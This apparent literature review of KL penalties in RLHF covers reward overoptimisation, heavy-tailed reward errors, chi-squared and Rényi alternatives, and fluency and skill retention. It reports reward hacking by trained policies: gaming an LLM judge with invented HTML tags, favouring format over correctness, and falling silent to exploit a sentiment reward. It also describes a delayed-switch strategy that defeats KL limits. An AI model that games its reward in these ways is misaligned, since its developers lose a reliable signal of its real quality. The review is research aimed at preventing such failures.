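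Gradient regularisation pushes the policy towards plateaus by penalising the squared size of the policy gradient. Calculating this penalty exactly would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates it from two gradients. It computes the ordinary gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to correct the update. The method needs no reference model and doesn't limit KL.

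The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, but language models have neither. It also covers only sharp errors. A proxy that consistently overrates a whole class of bad responses could have a plateau across that class, and gradient regularisation might then lead the policy to those responses.

Ackermann and colleagues report that reference resets have a similar effect. They train with a KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. In one run, the gradient grew just after each reset, then shrank along with the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses.

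They tested resets on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The figures are win rates against the dataset's summaries:

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

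The target distribution alone doesn't explain these gains. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k completed rounds have the same target as a single round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with and without resetting the reference model. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β worked as well as the resets. Lowering β each round while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed β, but not as well as the resets.

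The argument about k rounds is correct for policies that reach their targets, so at least some of these runs had not reached theirs. The resets also gave a higher gold reward at a given KL from the initial model. In Gao's experiment, the gold score depended only on KL, whatever the penalty. Ackermann's results show that this does not always hold, because the path a policy takes during training can change its true reward at a given KL.

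### Comparisons with no penalty at all

The reset experiments did not include a run without the penalty, but two other sets of experiments did. In the first, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final responses against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
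|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL, no regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| RL, gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, the second and third rows would be about equal, but the penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of this gain may be luck, since they reported the best of several β values and the unpenalised run had no β to tune. But the gap was largest for the 3B model, for which they tried only two values.

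Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in the 1.5B comparison and in two repeats with different sets of starting models and reward models. Resets did best with the most accurate reward model and came last with the other two. The win rate with the KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three comparisons, so the quality of the starting model and the reward model mattered more than the choice of regulariser.

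The second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. One version of the reward came from a program that checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the correctness check and rated each answer from 1 to 5, with the right answer in front of it. The table gives true accuracy on test problems after training:

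| Reward | Policy | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained against the judge without regularisation, the 1.5B policy ended up far worse than it began. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. The unregularised 0.5B policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. At this size, the benefit of the KL penalty was small compared with the variation between the three random seeds.

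When the program supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the 1.5B policy's. Even this reward had a weakness, because it gave up to 3 of its 5 points for formatting. Unregularised policies tended to produce the right format at the expense of correct answers, and gradient regularisation reduced this tendency.

The comparison between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation is less fair than it appears in the table. For GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues reused a KL coefficient of 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they gave that method a higher learning rate, which they had found to help it. The 1.5B results come from single runs. A better-tuned penalty might have lost less accuracy with the program and gained more with the judge.

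### Why the results disagree

The most striking result, 1.9% against 55.5%, is compatible with Gao's view that the penalty acts as early stopping. Both figures come from the end of training. In the unregularised 0.5B run that Ackermann and colleagues plotted, true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so an early checkpoint of the 1.5B policy might also have scored well. The AlpacaFarm results are harder to reconcile with that view, because every run there stopped early and the penalty still helped.

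Differences in clipping may explain part of this. Gao's unpenalised runs used PPO, which clips updates to limit how far each batch can move the policy. Gao and colleagues noted that clipping made KL grow much more slowly and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why. Liu's runs also made several clipped updates per batch. Ackermann's runs made only one, and clipping has no effect on the first update because the policy has not yet changed. Their unpenalised policy was therefore much less restrained, so adding a KL penalty could have a larger effect.

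This cannot be the whole explanation, because the KL penalty also appears to have helped in some experiments with PPO. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a different penalty, based on changes in the model's final layer, and compared it with PPO with and without a KL penalty. On Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred their method to plain PPO in 66% to 78% of cases across four test sets, but to PPO with a KL penalty in only 46% to 59%. This is indirect evidence that the KL penalty helped, since they did not compare the two PPO versions with each other in these tests.

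Early stopping has done better than the penalty in at least one case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking, and stopping Llama2-7B's training on the detector's signal gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty. A penalty is more useful to developers who have no such signal to tell them when to stop, because it can hold the policy at a moderate KL even if nobody notices that the true reward has started to fall. But choosing β well also requires knowing when the true reward starts to fall.

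The penalty also does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that keeping the policy closer to the reference still leaves it maximising a flawed proxy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the harm to individual updates. Methods like GRPO make a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. When the proxy scores a bad response above that average, training reinforces it. A KL penalty can limit how far such mistakes move the policy, but it does not distinguish them from useful updates, so it restrains both.

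This is probably why the penalty had such different effects with the two GSM8K rewards. Most of the drift improved the answers when the program gave the reward, so restraining the policy lowered accuracy, whereas much of the later drift with the judge was exploitation. But all of Ackermann's policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the main judge had 1.5 billion. A larger judge might be harder to exploit, and a larger policy might find subtler exploits, so these percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a frontier model.

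Whether the penalty helps also depends on how often the reference model cheats. If a checking program gives cheats the same reward as correct solutions, the target policy keeps the two in the reference model's ratio at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports small experiments on this effect. In one setting, training without a penalty made cheats a smaller share of accepted answers than they were under the base model. Raising β to 0.3 returned that share to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another setting, training without a penalty ended with only cheats, so the base model's mix would have been a large improvement.

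## What a KL limit can guarantee when the reward is wrong

Experiments with one reward model cannot rule out a worse outcome with another. A guarantee would have to cover every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference, including the one that exploits the reward model's errors most. Whether such a guarantee exists depends mainly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. To make this precise, write the proxy reward as

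r(x, y) = v(x, y) + δ(x, y),

where v is the true reward and δ is the error. If training raises the mean proxy reward by 3 and the mean error by 1, the true reward has risen by 2. So we need to know how far a policy at a given KL divergence can raise the mean error above its level under the reference policy.

### How far the mean error can rise

No policy can score more than β log Z on the penalised objective, as the derivation of the target distribution showed. That holds for any reward function, so it also holds for the error alone. With δ in place of r and t in place of 1/β, it becomes

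E_π[δ] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)/t + (1/t) log E_ref[exp(tδ)],

where E_π and E_ref average over responses from the policy and the reference. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every positive t, so we can pick whichever t gives the tightest bound, regardless of the β used in training.

The last term depends on how common extreme errors are. An error with mean m under the reference is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

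log E_ref[exp(t(δ − m))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, so "sub-Gaussian" roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Substituting the condition into the inequality gives

E_π[δ] − m ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). The mean error can therefore rise by at most 1.4σ at 1 nat and 4.5σ at 10 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for the reward itself, extending the earlier square-root limit from Gaussian to all sub-Gaussian rewards. A better training algorithm cannot exceed this bound, because for a given KL it depends only on the tails under the reference policy.

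Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The proxy reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is 1.12, and the best policy at a KL of 10 nats gains 5.0 in proxy reward. At most 2.2 of that gain can be error, so the true reward must have risen by at least 2.8. It has actually risen by 4.0, because a policy that maximises the proxy does not single out the errors. But if a poorly trained policy gains only 2 in proxy reward at the same KL, the whole gain could be error. In general, the true reward must have risen if the proxy gain divided by √(2 KL) exceeds the error's standard deviation.

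This test is hard to apply because σ is hard to estimate. Developers can collect careful human ratings for a few hundred of the reference model's responses and measure the spread of the reward's errors. But the sub-Gaussian condition also covers responses too rare to appear in such a sample, and a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can produce only responses that together make up one in 22,000 of the reference's outputs.

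If all errors lie within a range of width B, no assumption about tails is needed, but the resulting bound is weak. The errors are then sub-Gaussian with scale B/2, and the bound becomes B√(KL/2), which is half of B at half a nat and equals B at 2 nats. Since the mean error can never rise by more than B anyway, the bound is uninformative from 2 nats up. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were far above 2 nats.

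### What a KL budget allows for rare behaviour

The bounded-error result is weak because it allows for the worst case, in which the largest errors fall on rare responses and the policy moves towards exactly those. Suppose that some type of response has probability p under the reference and q under the policy. The cheapest way to get from p to q is to multiply the probabilities of all such responses by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The divergence is then

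KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Solving for q gives the largest share of the policy's output that the rare type can reach:

| Probability under the reference | Share at 0.1 nats | Share at 1 nat | Share at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 6% | 52% |

Rarity offers little protection because the KL needed to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If the type were a billion times rarer, at one in 10¹⁸, its share at 1 nat would fall only from 6% to 2.7%.

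Policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can differ widely in how often they produce a rare behaviour. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. With n = 1,000, its KL divergence from the reference is 5.9 nats, and a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference can rise to at most one in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence could show that behaviour in nearly a third of its responses.

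The shares in the table are upper limits, and a training run may stay far below them because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. In a run of a million episodes, a one-in-a-billion response will probably never appear unless training first makes something similar more common. A KL limit excludes any response with zero probability under the reference model, but language models normally give every token some probability.

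### Heavy-tailed errors

The sub-Gaussian bound fails if extreme errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has a mean proxy reward above M.

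A Pareto distribution shows how. Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is t⁻² for every t above 1, which gives a mean of 2. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻⁸. A policy that raises this to 0.001, and otherwise leaves the proportions alone, has a KL divergence of

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

One response in a thousand now has a reward of at least 10,000, so the mean rises by at least 10. It actually rises by about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution. A sub-Gaussian reward with a σ of 1 could rise by no more than 0.15 at this divergence. Going further into the tail makes the bargain better:

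| Reward threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00024 | 2,000 |

With tails this heavy, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The normalising constant Z is infinite, so the target distribution from the Bayesian derivation does not exist.

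The theorem covers only the proxy reward, and its implications for the true reward depend on whether the heavy tail comes from the true reward or from the error. If the true reward is light-tailed, a companion theorem shows that its mean approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. In this limit, the error accounts for all of the large proxy gain, and the policy is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

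They also show that the problem is not specific to KL. Suppose we accept only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the mean true reward of the accepted responses approaches the mean before selection, because a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error, which carries no information about quality.

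One experiment used a reward with the required flaw to test whether training could find such a policy. A reward model stood in for the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. PPO trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model while a controller adjusted β to hold the KL near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later it produced long runs of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that PPO can find the failure when the reward has this flaw, but the bonus was artificial and easy to discover.

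### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the target policy's mean true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reason is that the target multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which splits into exp(v/β) × exp(δ/β). If v and δ are independent under the reference, they stay independent under the target, so optimising the error takes nothing away from optimising the true reward. (The argument needs Z to be finite at every β, which is slightly stronger than light tails. Exponential tails count as light, but they make Z infinite once β is small enough.)

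Independence between the error and the true reward is a demanding assumption, and weaker assumptions that look sufficient can fail. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the average true reward have a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest proxy scores still come almost entirely from the middle band. Under extreme optimisation, the mean true reward therefore approaches 1, the top of that band. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the band a better response needs a smaller error to reach a high score.) If the band instead ran from two standard deviations below average to one below, the same optimisation would lower the mean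 true reward towards −1.

In practice, overoptimisation may arise because a reward model's error is not independent of a response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, yet Gao and colleagues had measured a clear fall in gold reward with models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the difference, since whatever raises the error may also make a response worse.

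Their tests covered two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is closer to the situation in RLHF, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. Roughly normal scores are light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors in them are light-tailed too.

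Samples of this size provide little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.4 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.019 in mean reward. Selecting the best of many ordinary samples would gain far more at the same KL. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so sequences with much higher scores could exist.

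Kwa and colleagues note that the heavy-tailed theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, and that any reward model with a limited input length is technically bounded because it has finitely many possible inputs. The theorem still matters if scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach. Clipping the reward would prevent the failure, but it would also hide real differences when the true reward has extreme values. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

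The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist. Many policies with very high proxy rewards may satisfy the same KL limit, and the training process determines which one is found. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL would more likely both keep growing, so the true reward could also improve. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap or a controller that holds KL at a target. A policy at the cap can make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by giving up some improvement in quality. Once exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality matters less to its total reward.

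### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

KL tolerates the policies in the Pareto table because it averages the log of the probability ratio, and a log grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − 1.

A response that the policy produces e¹⁰ times as often as the reference counts as 10 in the KL average and about 22,000 in the χ² average. In the Pareto table, the policy with the largest gain has a χ² divergence of 1,000,000, compared with 100 for each of the other two, even though its KL divergence from the reference is close to zero.

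The corresponding bound on the error takes one step. The rise in mean error is the reference's average of (π/π_ref − 1) × (δ − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' mean squares, so

rise in mean error ≤ √(χ² × variance of δ under the reference).

This requires only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have, including a Pareto distribution whose tail falls as t⁻³, though not the one above. A χ² limit also restrains rare behaviour far more than a comparable KL limit. At a χ² of 100, a response type that occurs once in a billion under the reference can reach 0.03% of the output. Such a policy can be up to 4.6 nats from the reference in KL, and a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would let the same type reach about 25%.

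The χ² bound is informative only if training has kept χ² small, though, so it is of little use for policies trained in the ordinary way. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a χ² of at least e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000, so the bound allows the mean error to rise by at least 148 standard deviations. If the errors are sub-Gaussian with a scale close to their standard deviation, the KL bound is much tighter, at 4.5 standard deviations.

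Tang and colleagues prove a closely related bound in which χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses are from the reward model's training data. The gap between the proxy and true objectives is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on that data. Staying near the reference policy therefore protects against errors only if the reward model was trained on responses similar to that policy's. New kinds of prompts also raise χ², even if the policy has not changed, because they differ from the prompts in the training data.

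#### A chi-squared version of DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to a reward learned from limited data. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its log. This corresponds to penalising both KL and χ², where χ² is defined with a factor of one half. If rewards have a range of R, the resulting target policy makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for χPO and 485 million for KL.

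In the earlier three-response example, the KL target at β = 0.1 put almost all the probability on the third response, which was the rarest and had the highest reward. The mixed target at the same β is about (0.22, 0.62, 0.16), which gives the third response a probability of only 0.16. This helps if the third response's high score is a mistake, but it loses a good deal of reward if the score is right.

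In one version of an example constructed by Huang and colleagues, where the learned reward is wrong, a safe response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have reference probabilities of 0.05 each and true rewards of 1 and 0. Neither appears in the preference data, and the learned reward swaps their values. A fourth response has the remaining probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the bad rare response has a probability of 0.94 under the KL target and 0.26 under the mixed target. The mean true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03 under the KL target and rises to 0.36 under the mixed target.

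Much of this gap comes from comparing the two penalties at the same β, where the mixed penalty is stronger. If each uses its own best β, the true rewards are about 0.34 and 0.37. Huang and colleagues prove that the advantage becomes much larger in versions where the rare responses are rarer and the dataset is bigger.

Their experiment has the same complication. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline:

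| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is smaller than the standard errors when each method uses its best setting. But χPO does far less damage when β is too small or training runs too long, which matters to a developer who can't reliably detect either problem. These results are about DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

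#### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that a reasonable proxy reward have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy.

Scale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits how far the remainder can rise. This gives

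gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the remainder can rise by at most 0.6. So if a policy's proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, its true reward must have risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. Every quantity in this bound can be estimated, and estimating ρ requires only trusted ratings for a sample of the reference policy's responses.

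The bound also suggests how strong the penalty should be. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same framework, explains the rule as keeping the policy closer to the reference when the correlation ρ is weak.

For agents, it matters what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares how the two policies choose actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there (the occupancy measure). In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that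 writes one response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The table shows the true reward in two of the five environments, with each method at its best penalty strength. The chatbot's true reward comes from a larger reward model. Glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Policy | Chatbot | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
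| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | Same as on actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | Same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, either penalty prevented a collapse. Their results differed by 0.13, less than the variation of 0.27 between random seeds with the KL penalty. For glucose control, penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions made a large difference, while switching from KL to χ² made little. The occupancy penalties are harder to apply because they require training an extra network to estimate the divergence.

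Any χ² penalty is also difficult to estimate from samples. In the first row of the Pareto table, nearly all of the policy's χ² of 100 comes from the one response in a thousand that has a ratio of 100,000. A batch of 512 responses would contain no such response about 60% of the time, and an estimate from that batch would miss nearly all of the χ².

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the heavy-tailed theorem with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²). By this measure the first Pareto policy is 4.6 nats from the reference, compared with 0.01 by KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the mean reward finite when tails fall like exp(−t^θ) for some θ above zero, including the heavy-tailed cases where θ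 is below 1. The result does not cover power laws such as the Pareto distribution, which have even heavier tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model's input, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

### When the reference is itself a prediction

All of these bounds compare the policy with the reference model. People trust that model because it imitates human writing, but it is only a learned approximation of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to this approximation while being very far from what people would write.

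Suppose the human demonstrators never give a certain reply, the reference gives it 1% of the time, and the policy gives it 5% of the time. The humans' KL divergence from the reference is 0.01 nats, so the reference imitates them very well by the measure that supervised fine-tuning minimises. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is also small, at 0.04 nats. But the policy's KL divergence from the humans is infinite, because it sometimes gives a reply they never give.

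The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives weight to every program that could explain human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose the rule "once event E happens, maximise the reward" is added to a program that fits the data. If E has never happened, the altered program fits equally well. The original gets more weight only because it is shorter, so the altered program must still get some weight, and the amount depends on how many extra bits the rule requires.

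A reinforcement learning policy can exploit this by waiting for E and then switching to maximising the reward. The switch increases the KL divergence only once, by roughly the length of the added rule, however long the policy continues afterwards. More human data only reduces the number of simple events that have never happened, which Cohen and colleagues prove is an extremely slow process. It does not directly reduce the imitator's weight on the rule.

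No real language model is such an imitator, so an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B tested for the same pattern. The trained policy played a teacher, the unmodified Mixtral played the student, and the reward was the sentiment of the student's replies. A KL budget of 10 or 20 nats covered the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the unmodified Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified Mixtral's conversations as better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy.

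When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy by its total KL rather than its average KL per token.

They also argue that real teachers would fall silent like this in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, so the policy must be more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is plausible, but the human rate is a guess. The experiment also does not show how much of the failure comes from Mixtral's imperfect imitation of people. Even if the base model imitated human conversation perfectly, a 10-nat limit would let a one-in-a-million response type become three-quarters of the output. A χ² penalty would penalise the switch to silence more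 heavily, but it would still compare the policy with Mixtral rather than with people.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It considers a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any of them. If the set contains the true explanation, this reference never gives an action more probability than the humans would, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the humans. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the true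 explanation.

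## Checking whether the penalty preserves fluency and skills

People who credit the KL penalty with preserving quality may mean that the text still reads well, that the model keeps the skills it had before reinforcement learning, or that its responses have merits such as truth or usefulness. A model can keep one of these and lose another, and the penalty affects each differently.

The KL penalty directly discourages unreadable text. If the policy is almost certain to write a token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, that token adds 13.8 nats to the KL term, which subtracts 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1. A token with a reference probability of one half adds at most 0.7 nats. Garbled text consists mostly of tokens that are very unlikely under the reference, so even a few words of it incur a large penalty.

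The penalty does not protect skills in this way, because training computes it only on responses to the training prompts. The same weights produce the answers to all other prompts, and the penalty does not measure how those answers change. It also does not measure the quality of a response, so a false sentence gets the same penalty as a true one if the policy gives both the same probability and the reference does too.

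### Readable text

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to write "Paris" over and over, although repeating the word earned no extra reward.

The policy did not need to repeat itself to earn the full reward. GPT-2 mentions Paris in about one text in 2,000, so a policy that wrote only those texts, in their usual proportions, would earn the full reward at a KL divergence of just 7.6 nats from the reference. But the unpenalised objective gives that policy and the repetitive one the same score, and training finds repetition easily because each text's reward applies to all of its tokens, which reinforces every "Paris" in a successful text. A model that is likely to write the word at every position is almost certain to write it at least once.

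The penalty breaks the tie between texts with equal reward by favoring those that are more probable under GPT-2. At β = 0.1, 92% of texts in the target distribution mention Paris, but an endless string of "Paris" is still as rare relative to ordinary sentences about the city as it was in GPT-2.

In their experiment with very positive text, training on the classifier's output alone produced phrases such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". The KL-penalised policy and the policy rewarded with GPT-2's probability for the text were also repetitive, but their sentences were natural. This is further evidence that the log π_ref half of the penalty is what keeps text readable.

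The penalty is weaker against repetition than against gibberish. Language models tend to assign a high probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared several times. If the reference model gives the next repeat a probability of 90%, that repeat adds at most about 0.1 nats, and a hundred repeats lower the reward by only about one point at β = 0.1. The same effect reduced the penalty on the policy that learned to stay silent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral.

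### Fluent text of the worst kind

A bug at OpenAI in 2019 showed that a model can write fluent text that is still very bad. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, and they had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations labelers would rate lowest. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

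According to the paper, the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and this kept the text natural. That is puzzling at first, since a flipped penalty should reward drift. The likely explanation is that the code negated the whole penalised reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), and separately flipped the sign of the penalty inside it. The two changes to the penalty cancel, which leaves

−r − β log(π/π_ref).

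The target distribution is then proportional to π_ref × exp(−r/β), which is natural text reweighted towards the lowest scores.

A KL measurement might well have missed the bug. If rewards under the reference are symmetric around their mean, the inverted target has the same KL divergence from the reference as the intended one. Reading a few samples during training would have revealed the problem, but the researchers were asleep and noticed it only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, much as Toyota workers can stop the production line.

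Staying close to the reference model also preserves its faults. In the same project's work on summarisation, the researchers checked the accuracy of 30 summaries per model on each of two datasets. The reference, GPT-2 without fine-tuning, produced 6 accurate summaries on each dataset. The policy trained on human preferences moved away from the reference and produced 26 and 29, mainly because it had learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

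The penalty can still improve output quality indirectly, by limiting reward hacking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers' ratings of InstructGPT models were highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2.

### Skills outside the training prompts

The InstructGPT project also tested whether a stronger penalty could protect existing skills. Reinforcement learning had made GPT-3 worse at several standard benchmarks despite the KL penalty, a loss that the researchers called an "alignment tax". They tried two remedies. One was to raise β. The other was to add a second term to the objective,

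γ E[log π(x)],

where x is a passage of pretraining text. This term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter model when the prompt included some solved examples. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
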